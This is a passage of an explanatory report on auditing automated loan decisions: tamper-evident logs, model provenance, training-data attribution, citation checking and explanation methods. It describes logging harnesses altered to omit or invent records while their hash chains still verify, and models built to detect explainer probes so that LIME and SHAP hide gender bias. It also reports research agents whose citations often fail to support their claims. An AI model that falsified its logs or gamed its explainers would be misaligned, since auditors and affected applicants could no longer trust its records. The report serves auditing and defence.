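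Shaw then changed one database setting so that the system no longer waited for writes to reach the disk. In five runs with a database crash, the system lost seven decisions that it had already returned. The chain still passed verification every time, because the lost entries were the newest and losing them only shortened the chain.

Mismatches also occurred in the other direction. In the 70 runs, 287 requests got no answer even though the decision was in the chain, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline. So an auditor can't treat a recorded decision as proof that the action followed.

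On Shaw's laptop, one customer organisation's chain could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second with acceptable delays. If each of the four events in the loan log took as much work as one of these decisions, that rate would still allow more than a million applications a day, so a bank can wait for each record to be written to disk. The bank also has to choose what happens when a record can't be saved. By default, the system lets the action go ahead and notes the gap. Shaw recommends blocking the action wherever the rules are meant to be enforced, and a short delay in refusing a loan does little harm. The tests did not include a power failure, and Shaw built both the system and the program that checked it.

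### Complete and true records

All of these methods can show that a record has not changed since it was written, but not that it was complete or true when it was written. If the bank's software never records a refusal, every hash will still match.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* with aider, a coding agent. An agent's harness is the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, and it usually writes the log as well. They added a hash chain to aider's harness and made the harness write false records while it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

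Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several together, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This problem, or a similar one involving invalid arguments, affected 19 of 28 runs of the unmodified software with one model. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

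Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better cryptography can't close this gap. If the bank's agent broke the rules once and the bank left that case out of the log, the log would have the same entries, hashes and signatures as if the case had never occurred, so no method that reads only the log could tell the difference. According to *Mandato*, an auditor can verify a log's completeness without trusting the operator, but by Zhao's argument that can hold only for entries that reached the log.

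A second record kept by someone else can reveal entries missing from a log. In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four from the agent's account. This doesn't prove that the agent's log is incomplete, since a person may have sent the fourth email from the same account. Zhao also points out that one well-documented violation is enough to refute the firm's claim, but confirming the claim requires evidence that no email is missing.

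Dai and colleagues measured how well such a comparison works. Their second recorder sat outside the harness and logged all traffic with the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. A program then compared the two records, treating entries missing from the harness's log as omissions and entries found only there as inventions or changes. With rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. In an earlier test, the number of false alarms depended heavily on the rules. The comparison wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it used only the exceptions named beforehand, but only one after the team added more exceptions.

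The second recorder has to be independent of whoever might falsify the first one's record. Dai and colleagues assumed an honest operator. An auditor of the bank could not, so the researchers also obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls, all of which matched the second recorder's log exactly. Under AIREP, two different signing keys likewise don't count as proof of independence, because one party can hold both.

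The bank's language model provider, the outside firm that runs its scoring model, and its mail service could each hold part of a second record. An auditor could check that every refusal letter has a log entry and that every logged refusal has a letter. The scoring firm's log would show whether the bank had changed €1,150 to €2,490. If any of these parties has deleted its log, the auditor should report that evidence as missing, as AIREP's comparison program does, and not count it as agreement. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest that hardware attestation could also make the recorder harder to bypass.

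Even complete, matching records can contain a false statement, such as the applicant's monthly income of €1,150.

### Deleting personal data

In the EU, people can ask a company to delete their personal data, with exceptions such as when the law requires the company to keep it. But a hash chain is designed to expose any removed entry. If the bank deletes the applicant's events, the chain breaks, and an auditor can't easily tell a lawful deletion from a cover-up.

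The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, finalised its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* in July 2026. The board strongly discourages storing personal data on a blockchain as readable text, and describes ways to keep the data elsewhere and put only a hash or a similar code on the chain. It also prefers blockchains where an authority controls who takes part, because responsibility is clearer, whereas Bindschaedler and colleagues favour open ones to allow outside verification. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that a single company runs for itself, but the EDPB considers the protective measures useful there too.

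A plain hash may not hide the data. A monthly income in whole euros up to €10,000 has about 10,000 possible values, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly and see which one matches. Abak warns of this for any data that are easy to guess. The bank can prevent it by hashing each value together with a secret key or a long random number.

Another remedy is to encrypt the applicant's data, store them outside the chain, and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. The chain remains intact, since it contains only hashes, but nobody can read the data any more. This only works if the key can't be recreated. In Agent Flight Recorder, each event has its own key, so the bank can let an auditor read three events without revealing the rest. But the software calculates those keys from a key for the whole batch, so a deleted event key can be recreated as long as the batch key exists. The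 batch keys can be recreated in the same way from a master key. A separate random key for each applicant would avoid this, but the bank would have many more keys to protect.

It is unclear whether destroying the key satisfies the law, and Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that it does. *Federated Sovereign Transport Protocol (FSTP)* (2026) describes a system where the content can be deleted while its hash stays in the chain, but it also leaves the legal question to lawyers in each country. In *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, the law firm Slaughter and May criticises the board for not explaining when hashed or encrypted data stop being personal data.

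People also have a right to have wrong data corrected. A bank would normally do this by adding a new entry with the right figure, but Slaughter and May note that the EDPB thinks correction may sometimes require deleting the old one. Deleting it could hurt the applicant's complaint, because the wrong figure in the log is her best evidence until the complaint is settled, even though she needs the bank to use €2,490 when it reconsiders her application.

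## Tracing models, data and sources

The log of the refusal lists version 4.2 of the scoring model, the language model and the files that the agent opened. Even if these entries are correct, the auditor still has to find out where each item came from. This means tracing the steps from the training data to the finished model, then to the copy in service, and finally to one letter.

| Link | What the auditor must establish | In the loan case |
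|---|---|---|
| Data to model | Which records trained the model, and where they came from | The past loans behind version 4.2 |
| Released model to running model | Who published the files, and what anyone changed afterwards | Whether the language model is the original or a compressed copy |
| Training example to output | Which examples shaped this output | Why the model takes a payslip to be monthly |
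| Document to output | Which passage supports each statement | The payslip and the lending policy behind the letter |

### Signing the model files

A language model is a folder of files. The largest hold its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and others hold its settings and the rules for splitting text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing the whole folder. The publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest.

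The publisher can sign with its own key or use Sigstore, an open-source signing service. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training software obtains a certificate tied to the identity of a developer or program, valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature then goes into a public log, where a company can spot a model that an employee released in its name without permission.

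A valid signature shows who published the files and that they haven't changed since. It doesn't include how the publisher made them. Maruseac and colleagues planned to add fields for training data sources, model version and hardware. A signature also can't show an outsider which files the bank's server has loaded. That requires hardware attestation or a cryptographic proof.

Some large publishers have adopted the format. NVIDIA signs all of its own models in its catalogue, and OpenSSF, the foundation behind the specification, and Google's model hub Kaggle have built a prototype that signs models automatically on upload. When *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face, the main hub for open models, with three other registries, authors could sign individual changes to a Hugging Face repository, but the company had no stated policy on signing. Signatures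 protect only those who check them, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that operators still have to arrange that check by hand when a server downloads a model.

### Compressed copies

Suppose the bank's language model is open, so anyone can download it. Many people run such models as quantized copies, which store each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen and so need less memory. Usually someone other than the original developer makes the quantized copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't show that the copy is faithful to the original. To check that, an auditor has to repeat the quantization and compare hashes.

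*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most downloaded repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for compressed models. None of the 198 that contained a model recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. This was partly inevitable, because GGUF has no fields for the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings, all of which can affect rounding. But the publishers' descriptions of the files didn't provide the missing information either.

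Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that disclosed more than most. Using only the published information, they failed with every file in the most common four-bit format. They reproduced seven of eight compressed files bit for bit after adding two missing details: a compiler setting that affects rounding and, for some models, the precision used for each part. One value of the compiler setting gave identical results on every platform they tested and worsened the model's predictions by only 0.06% on a standard measure. Making new models reproducible therefore looks easy, although they could not reproduce an older release even with these details.

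An auditor who downloads the original model and tests it on payslips may never see the bank's error if compression caused it.

### Build statements and parts lists

Developers can record how a model came about with two kinds of document borrowed from ordinary software. The first is a signed statement about a step in the build. In-toto, an open framework, defines the statement's format, which contains a file's hash, the type of claim, and the claim itself. SLSA, a set of security levels for software, uses this format to record who or what built the file. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record includes the instructions, parameters, environment settings, and hashes of all inputs. For version 4.2, the statement would contain the hash of the table of past loans, so an auditor could check that the bank had handed over the right table.

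The statement can be trusted only as far as the developer, who could train on one table and sign the hash of another. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a proof of concept, reduces that risk by having a platform, rather than the developer, run the training, hash the dataset and the model, and sign the result.

The other document is a parts list, or bill of materials. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main formats, began as inventories of software components and their licences, and both now have extensions for models and datasets. If a dataset turns out to be faulty, a company can search its parts lists for every model trained on it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that these lists don't record how a change was made, including which tools produced it and whether a person reviewed it. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, observes that both formats describe a model's lineage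 but provide no cryptographic way to verify it, and *TAIBOM* (2025) calls their guarantees limited and often unverifiable.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source generator to make CycloneDX parts lists for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The lists scored 54 out of 100 for completeness on average, and the best scored 69. All of them identified the model, 73% included a licence, 39% named a dataset, and 17% mentioned technical limitations. Only 211 had a description with any real content. Some fields, such as intended use, were empty in every list, probably as much because of the generator as because of the publishers. Since the researchers made the lists themselves, the study measures what publishers disclose, not how many supply their own parts lists.

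### Where the data came from

A parts list may name a dataset without describing it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed "datasheets" to describe a dataset's composition, how its makers collected it, its intended uses and its licence. A datasheet for version 4.2 would give the years and districts the loans came from. It should also note that the bank has repayment records only for people it lent to. If it made few loans in the applicant's district, the model had very few cases from there to learn from.

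The best evidence on the reliability of dataset documentation concerns licences. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular collections back to their creators. More than 70% had no licence specified on the sites that hosted them. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the dataset's creator had chosen, often a more permissive one. The team cut the share without a licence to 30% by checking papers and original repositories, so much of the missing information existed but had been lost in copying.

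*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced licences along 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application, and 62.3% of the chains included at least one item with no declared licence. Where all three items had one, permissive licences survived from dataset to application 95.1% of the time, while every category with stricter conditions, such as a ban on commercial use, survived less than 7% of the time. The widely used model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 has a permissive licence, but nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence and three require anyone who adapts them to keep the same terms.

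Permissive licences require anyone who passes the work on to include the licence text, but even correctly labelled models and datasets may lack it. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found the text missing from 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models they checked.

All these chains start from models whose publishers name the training data, but *Don't Trust the Label* found that this is true of only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face. Erfan and colleagues report a higher figure, 39%, probably in large part because they excluded the many models that hardly anyone downloads. A missing licence doesn't itself harm the loan applicant, but if publishers lose track of something as simple as a licence, an auditor can't rely on their labels for harder matters, such as whose records a dataset contains.

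### Finding the same words in the training data

If a developer has published all of a model's training data, an auditor can search it for wording from the model's output. OLMoTrace, a free tool from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), does this for the institute's open OLMo models. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) report that the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, and takes 4.46 seconds on average for an answer of about 460 tokens.

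Searching the training text for a phrase is fast because of an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. In the text "pay the loan or pay the fine", the two positions that begin with "pay the" are next to each other in the list. The program compares the phrase with the entry in the middle of the list to find which half it must be in, then repeats the process on that half. A list of 4.6 trillion positions takes about 42 of these steps.

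For each point in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest passage starting there that also appears in the training data. It does this with one search, looking up all the text from that point to the end of the answer in a sorted index of the training data. The full text is almost never there, but the search stops where it would be, and one of the two neighbouring entries shares the longest possible opening with it. OLMoTrace then keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the whole conversation.

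This method fails when the wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code and found that, once variables were renamed, it stopped ranking the true source of longer extracts first.

Liu and colleagues warn against assuming that a training document caused a model's output because the two share text. A phrase like "your income is too low" may appear in thousands of documents, in which case deleting the one displayed would not change the output. The model may also have learned the same thing from passages that use none of those words.

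Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether a language model still gets facts right when the matching sentences are removed from its training data. They trained a small model on Wikipedia and checked it on 3,221 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. It got roughly 660 right. They then trained a second model from scratch without the sentences that mentioned both halves of any of those 660 facts, and without many that mentioned only one half. The second model got 261 of these facts wrong but still got about 400 right. Some sentences may have slipped through the filter, but a model can also produce the right answer from related facts and from which answers are common.

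### Estimating influence

To call a training example a cause is to claim that the output would have been different without it. Retraining a large model once for every example is impossible, so researchers estimate the effect with influence functions. In the standard form, the influence of a training example z on an output q is:

I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text.
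- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the training example. It has one number for each of the model's parameters (its weights), showing how the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. ∇L(q) is the same for the output.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how the gradients themselves change as the parameters move, averaged over all the training data. It describes how firmly the rest of the data holds each parameter in place, and H⁻¹ is its inverse.
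- The raised T means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry and added up, after H⁻¹ has adjusted one of them.

In a model with one parameter, gradients of 2 and 3 and a Hessian of 6 give an influence of 2 × 3 ÷ 6 = 1. If the Hessian is 1.5, the parameter moves more easily and the influence is 4. A positive score means removing the example should make the output less likely.

For a model with four billion parameters, H would have 16 quintillion entries, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a point where no small change could reduce the loss, but developers usually stop training before that.

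Sindlinger and colleagues checked the estimates against facts and grammar rules that their models had failed to learn once the relevant sentences were removed. For facts, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact in one training set, and at most 26% did in the other. For grammar, the figures ranged from 30% to 86%, depending on the rule. Many of the other sentences were related to the target and may have helped the model learn it. The models were tiny by current standards, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which the results were no better. Documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

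Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found one reason for such failures. They taught the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B invented facts, so they knew which documents each fact came from. The TRAK method found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but less than 10% when there were 50. A simple keyword search did far better, helped by the distinctive invented names.

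The gradients caused the problem. A token's usual gradient is scaled by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so a token predicted with 99% confidence keeps only 1% of its weight. The words that state a well-learned fact therefore add little to a document's score compared with the rest of its text. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document only by its most influential tokens, which raised the share of correct documents they found by 35 to 72 percentage points. In one case, the correct document moved from 582nd place out of 1,000 to first. Removing the factor also improved results on an existing benchmark, but gains that large are unlikely on ordinary training data, where the same fact appears in many forms and its true sources are unknown.

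For a large language model, an influence ranking gives an auditor leads to follow up. A scoring model is usually small enough to retrain, so the auditor doesn't need an influence estimate. The auditor can retrain version 4.2 without the loans from the years in question and see whether the applicant's score changes.

### Tying a statement to its document

The letter also depends on the documents the agent read that morning. A retrieval system splits documents into passages, picks those most relevant to the task and adds them to the model's prompt, each with a label. The model attaches these labels to the sentences of its answer as citations. A person or another model can then compare each sentence with the passage it cites. For an audit, each citation has to identify the exact version of the document, for instance by its hash.

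Cited pages often don't support the claims they are cited for. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. More searching lowered this rate, which fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 when the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150.

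Newer models have since replaced these. The scoring was also strict, counting uncertain cases as failures and applying a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. Results on other tests vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark where accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another where the best system reached 65%.

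Many such systems divide the work among several agents, and errors can enter at any handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, located errors in three open-source research systems by comparing each agent's sentences with the input it had received. They checked for statements the input didn't support, reliance on uncited input, and missing or incomplete citations. Agents that worked from a single document did best. In one system, an agent that summarised one page at a time made mistakes in 0.9% of sentences, while in another, summaries of all the results of a search had mistakes in 62%. In the second system, the agent that assembled the final reports introduced 85% of their errors. These figures are approximate, because a language model did the checking and agreed exactly with human judges on only 76% of a sample of 50 sentences. The method needs a record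 of what passed between the agents, which a full trace would supply.

The refusal letter draws on a payslip, some bank statements and a page of lending rules, so it should be easier to get right than a research report. But the agent gave the applicant's income as €1,150 a month, when the payslip is marked "fortnightly". A check that only looked for the figure €1,150 on the payslip would miss this mistake, so the checker has to compare the whole claim with the document. The minimum score of 600 is easier to confirm from the lending policy of 1 September. No document can confirm the letter's reason, that her income was too low for her debts, because that depends on how the scoring model arrived at a score of 540.

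## Explaining a decision from its inputs

To check the reason given in the refusal letter, an auditor must find out how version 4.2 of the scoring model turned the applicant's income, debts and months in her job into a score of 540. The model works on structured data, a table with the same columns for every applicant. Researchers have several well-developed methods for explaining such models, but language models need different ones.

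People want different things from an explanation. An applicant refused by a bank needs grounds to contest the decision, such as a wrong figure. A developer at the bank needs to find faults in the model. An auditor needs a test that works across thousands of cases, even if the bank would rather hide the answer.

### Models that people can read

The most direct solution is to use a model simple enough to read. In logistic regression, the software multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Anyone who has the weights can work out by hand how much the applicant's income added to the total. But an extra €100 a month adds the same amount whether the applicant earns €1,000 or €10,000, which is unlikely to match how people repay loans.

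A generalised additive model is more flexible because it replaces each weight with a curve:

score = starting value + f₁(income) + f₂(debts) + f₃(months in job)

The bank can plot the three curves, and a developer who sees the income curve dip at €3,000 for no obvious reason has found a possible fault. The Explainable Boosting Machine, from Microsoft Research, learns curves like these with techniques borrowed from more complex models, and can add terms for pairs of inputs that matter in combination.

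InterpretML, the open-source library that supplies the Explainable Boosting Machine, publishes a comparison with other models. On a census dataset where the task is to identify people with high incomes, each model is scored by the chance that it ranks a random high earner above a random person who isn't one. The Explainable Boosting Machine scored 0.928. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.927, and logistic regression scored 0.907. These are the developers' own figures, but *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that a decade of credit-scoring benchmarks also shows tree ensembles ahead of logistic regression by a margin that is "material but not overwhelming". A bank that chose a readable model would probably lose little accuracy, and its explanations would be exact instead of estimated.

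### Fitting a simple model around one case

Many lenders want to explain a complex model they already have. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) does this with a simple model that only has to match the complex one for applicants similar to the one in question. The software makes up a few thousand applicants by randomly changing her figures and gets the scoring model's output for each. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the made-up applicants who resemble her most, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

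Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the goal as finding the linear model g that minimises:

Σ π(x′) [f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

- x′ is a made-up applicant, and the sum runs over all of them.
- f(x′) is the scoring model's output and g(x′) the linear model's.
- π(x′) is larger the closer x′ is to the real applicant.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for using many inputs, which keeps the explanation short.

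The linear model may fit poorly even close to the applicant. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) applied LIME to 120 people from the same kind of census data, with 5,000 made-up variations of each. In the median case, the linear model accounted for 54.5% of the variation in the real model's output nearby. In a fifth of cases, it accounted for less than half. An explanation with a fit that low may be a poor description of the model that made the decision.

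### Dividing the score among the inputs

Shapley values come from a 1953 method for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Here the inputs are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's score and an average score.

In a simpler example than version 4.2, a model computes an approval score between 0 and 1 from only two inputs, income and missed payments. Its average score over past applicants is 0.60. To find the score when only the applicant's income is known, the software combines her income with each past applicant's missed payments and averages the outputs, which gives 0.50. The same method gives 0.45 when only her missed payments are known. The score is 0.30 when both are known.

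The effect of each input depends on which one the software adds first, so the method averages over the possible orders:

| Order | Change from income | Change from missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.60 = −0.10 | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 |
| Missed payments first | 0.30 − 0.45 = −0.15 | 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 |
| Average | −0.125 | −0.175 |

The two values add up to −0.30, exactly the gap between 0.60 and 0.30. For n inputs, the value of input i is:

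φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of inputs that doesn't include i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the average score when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i, the second is the change in the average score from adding i to S, and the sum runs over every possible S.

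With 14 inputs, there are 16,384 combinations to evaluate, and each further input doubles the number. SHAP, the main open library for Shapley values, has two methods that avoid evaluating every combination. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of combinations and works on any model. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate exact values quickly, so a bank with a tree-based model avoids sampling error.

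### Choosing the comparison

In the example, missed payments matter more than income, but the order reverses if the bank compares the applicant with people it approved instead of with all past applicants. Suppose that approved applicants score 0.80 on average, and that this average falls to 0.55 when only her income is known and to 0.60 when only her missed payments are known. Her own score is still 0.30. Income's contribution is now the average of −0.25 and −0.30, or −0.275, while that of missed payments is −0.225. Income now matters more because approved applicants differ from the rest mainly in their incomes.

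Both calculations are correct, but one explains why she scored below the average applicant and the other explains why she scored below a successful one. If the bank can choose the comparison group, known as the baseline, after seeing the results, it can often choose which reason comes first.

The explanation also depends on how the software fills in unknown inputs. In the example, it filled in missed payments from all past applicants, whatever their incomes. It could instead have used only applicants with incomes like hers. Suppose a model ignores an applicant's district, but people there earn less than average. The first approach gives the district a value of zero, because changing it never changes the score. The second gives it a negative value, because learning the district lowers the expected score. A developer checking what the model calculates would want the zero, but an auditor looking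 for discrimination may want to know that the district predicts refusals.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that anyone who reports a Shapley value without specifying this choice "has reported an underdetermined quantity". The two versions agree only when the inputs are independent of each other. That is rare in lending, where age, years in a job and account balance tend to rise together.

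### Finding what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision. For an applicant rejected for scoring below 600, the software searches for the most similar made-up applicant who scores at least 600. DiCE, an open-source library, generates several such alternatives at once.

Suppose the bank told the applicant that version 4.2 would have approved her if her monthly income had been at least €1,500 and everything else had stayed the same. She earns about €2,490, so she would know that the bank had the wrong figure. This explanation would help her contest the refusal more than a list of Shapley values would.

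She can't tell from Shapley values what to change. In the earlier example, her income had a Shapley value of −0.125, but replacing it with past applicants' incomes while keeping her missed payments would raise her score by 0.15 on average, from 0.30 to 0.45. Sarpong and Commey found such values misread in published papers as the effect of changing an input, or as causes in the outside world.

Counterfactuals have weaknesses too. A decision usually has many, and which one is closest depends on how the software weighs a euro of income against a month of employment. Some, such as being five years older, are useless as advice. Counterfactuals also describe only the current model, so an applicant who pays off a debt on the bank's advice could still be refused once the bank updates to version 4.3.

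### The state of the open libraries

Developers still maintain most of the main libraries for these methods. SHAP released version 0.51.0 on 4 March 2026 (*Release notes*) and has since released version 0.52.0. InterpretML released version 0.7.7 on 14 March 2026, and CRAN's *Package {interpret}* (2026) lists a February release for the statistical language R. shapr, another open library for Shapley values, works in R and Python.

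LIME is the exception. Nobody seems to be repairing it, which is a risk for any bank or auditor that relies on it. The security company Snyk rated the library inactive in December 2024, four years after its last release. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, dated the last code update to July 2024 and counted 124 open issues. Yet people still downloaded LIME about 113,000 times a week in May 2026, according to DepScope.

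### Different methods, different reasons

Two methods can give different explanations of the same decision. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who explain models as part of their jobs. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

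The team then ran six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on models trained on real data. One dataset came from the COMPAS program for predicting reoffending, and another covered 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, perhaps because it has 20 inputs instead of seven.

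Some of this disagreement is unsurprising because the methods calculate different things. Sarpong and Commey argue that disagreement counts against a method only when both methods explain the same output, using the same baseline and treatment of unknown inputs. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one explanation and never learns that another method would have put a different reason first. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explainers agree more. This would make explanations easier to use, but two methods that agree can still both be wrong.

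A single method can also give slightly different values when run twice on the same case, as LIME and KernelSHAP do because they rely on random samples. Patel measured this variation and then checked whether a routine change in data preparation, grouping ages into three equal-width bands, had a larger effect. With the bands, the model treated everyone under 41 as 29. This reversed its decision for 5.8% of the 120 people. For 94% of the 120, the decision stayed the same but KernelSHAP's value for age moved well beyond its normal variation.

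The three most important inputs almost never changed, so giving a short list of reasons seems safer than giving exact amounts. The model received different ages, so some change in the explanations was reasonable. Patel tested only one model on one dataset. LIME was about five times noisier than KernelSHAP from run to run at the settings used.

Other researchers define stability differently, so their scores aren't comparable with Patel's. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored LIME's stability on the German loan data between 0.64 and 0.79 out of 1, depending on the kind of tree ensemble it explained. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both LIME and SHAP so unstable on a neural network trained on banking data that it left them out of its main analysis.

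### Models built to deceive the explainer

These problems can arise at an honest bank, but Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest one could exploit the explainer's made-up applicants. These applicants often look odd, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The researchers trained a detector to tell real people from made-up ones, then built a model that made biased decisions about applicants the detector judged real and harmless decisions about the rest. Since LIME and SHAP learn mostly from made-up applicants, they explained the harmless part of the model.

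On the German loan data, the biased part decided by gender alone. For 91% of the test cases, LIME instead gave the most weight to loan payments as a share of income, the input that the harmless part used. SHAP did the same for 85%. The model built to fool LIME made the same decision as the biased model for every real applicant, but the one built to fool SHAP matched the biased model's decisions only 80% of the time.

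The attack on LIME needed an accurate detector, but once it had one, it worked almost completely. SHAP began to give misleading answers with a much weaker detector, though the effect grew more gradually. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results on the COMPAS data and tried to combine the two methods' strengths by multiplying their values for each input. The combination resisted deception up to about the same detector accuracy as LIME, then failed more gradually as accuracy rose. But they tested it only against detectors built to fool LIME or SHAP separately. A bank that knew its auditor used the combination could train a detector to fool it, and Chauhan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no fair comparison yet.

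Another defence is to generate only applicants so realistic that the detector could not tell them from real ones. This requires another model, which the auditor also has to check. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites a proof that a company can disguise an unfair model, even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model itself.

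An auditor should therefore begin with the decisions. In the German example, a table of approvals by gender would have exposed the bias, because the model had to discriminate against real people to have any effect. Realistic pairs of applications that differ only in gender would also work. Subtler bias is harder to establish this way, since the groups may also differ in income or debts. One option is to compare explanations across groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tests for unfairness in the distribution of explanations over many people, and found SHAP more stable than LIME for this purpose. But a model built to deceive SHAP could distort this test too.

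### Whether explanations help people decide

A correct explanation can still lead people to worse decisions. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists understood explanation tools poorly and couldn't use them effectively to find faults in models. In another study, by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who worked with supposedly interpretable models could be worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes. If the same holds at the bank, an employee reviewing the refusal might study a clear chart of the reasons for the score and overlook the implausible income.

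Krishna and colleagues also showed about two dozen researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. In 86% of responses about how they resolve such conflicts, they either relied on arbitrary rules, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

Neither result shows that explanations are useless, and a counterfactual that contains a wrong figure might help an applicant a great deal. The bank could test its explanations by planting errors in a set of files, giving reviewers the explanations for half of the files, and comparing how many errors they catch with and without them.

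### The legal right to an explanation

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested her credit was very good.

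Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). The Court ruled that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data in an automated decision. The right covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. The refused loan fits this description because no employee reviewed it.

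The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the law. A company can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that its system is too complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used. For credit scoring, the Court suggested it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the Austrian court confirmed that the real assessment differed from the one the woman received, the agency would have to explain the difference.

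An expert in the Austrian proceedings had asked for much more, including the formula, the value assigned to each piece of the woman's data, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year. That list would be more useful to an auditor than to an applicant. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from the right altogether.

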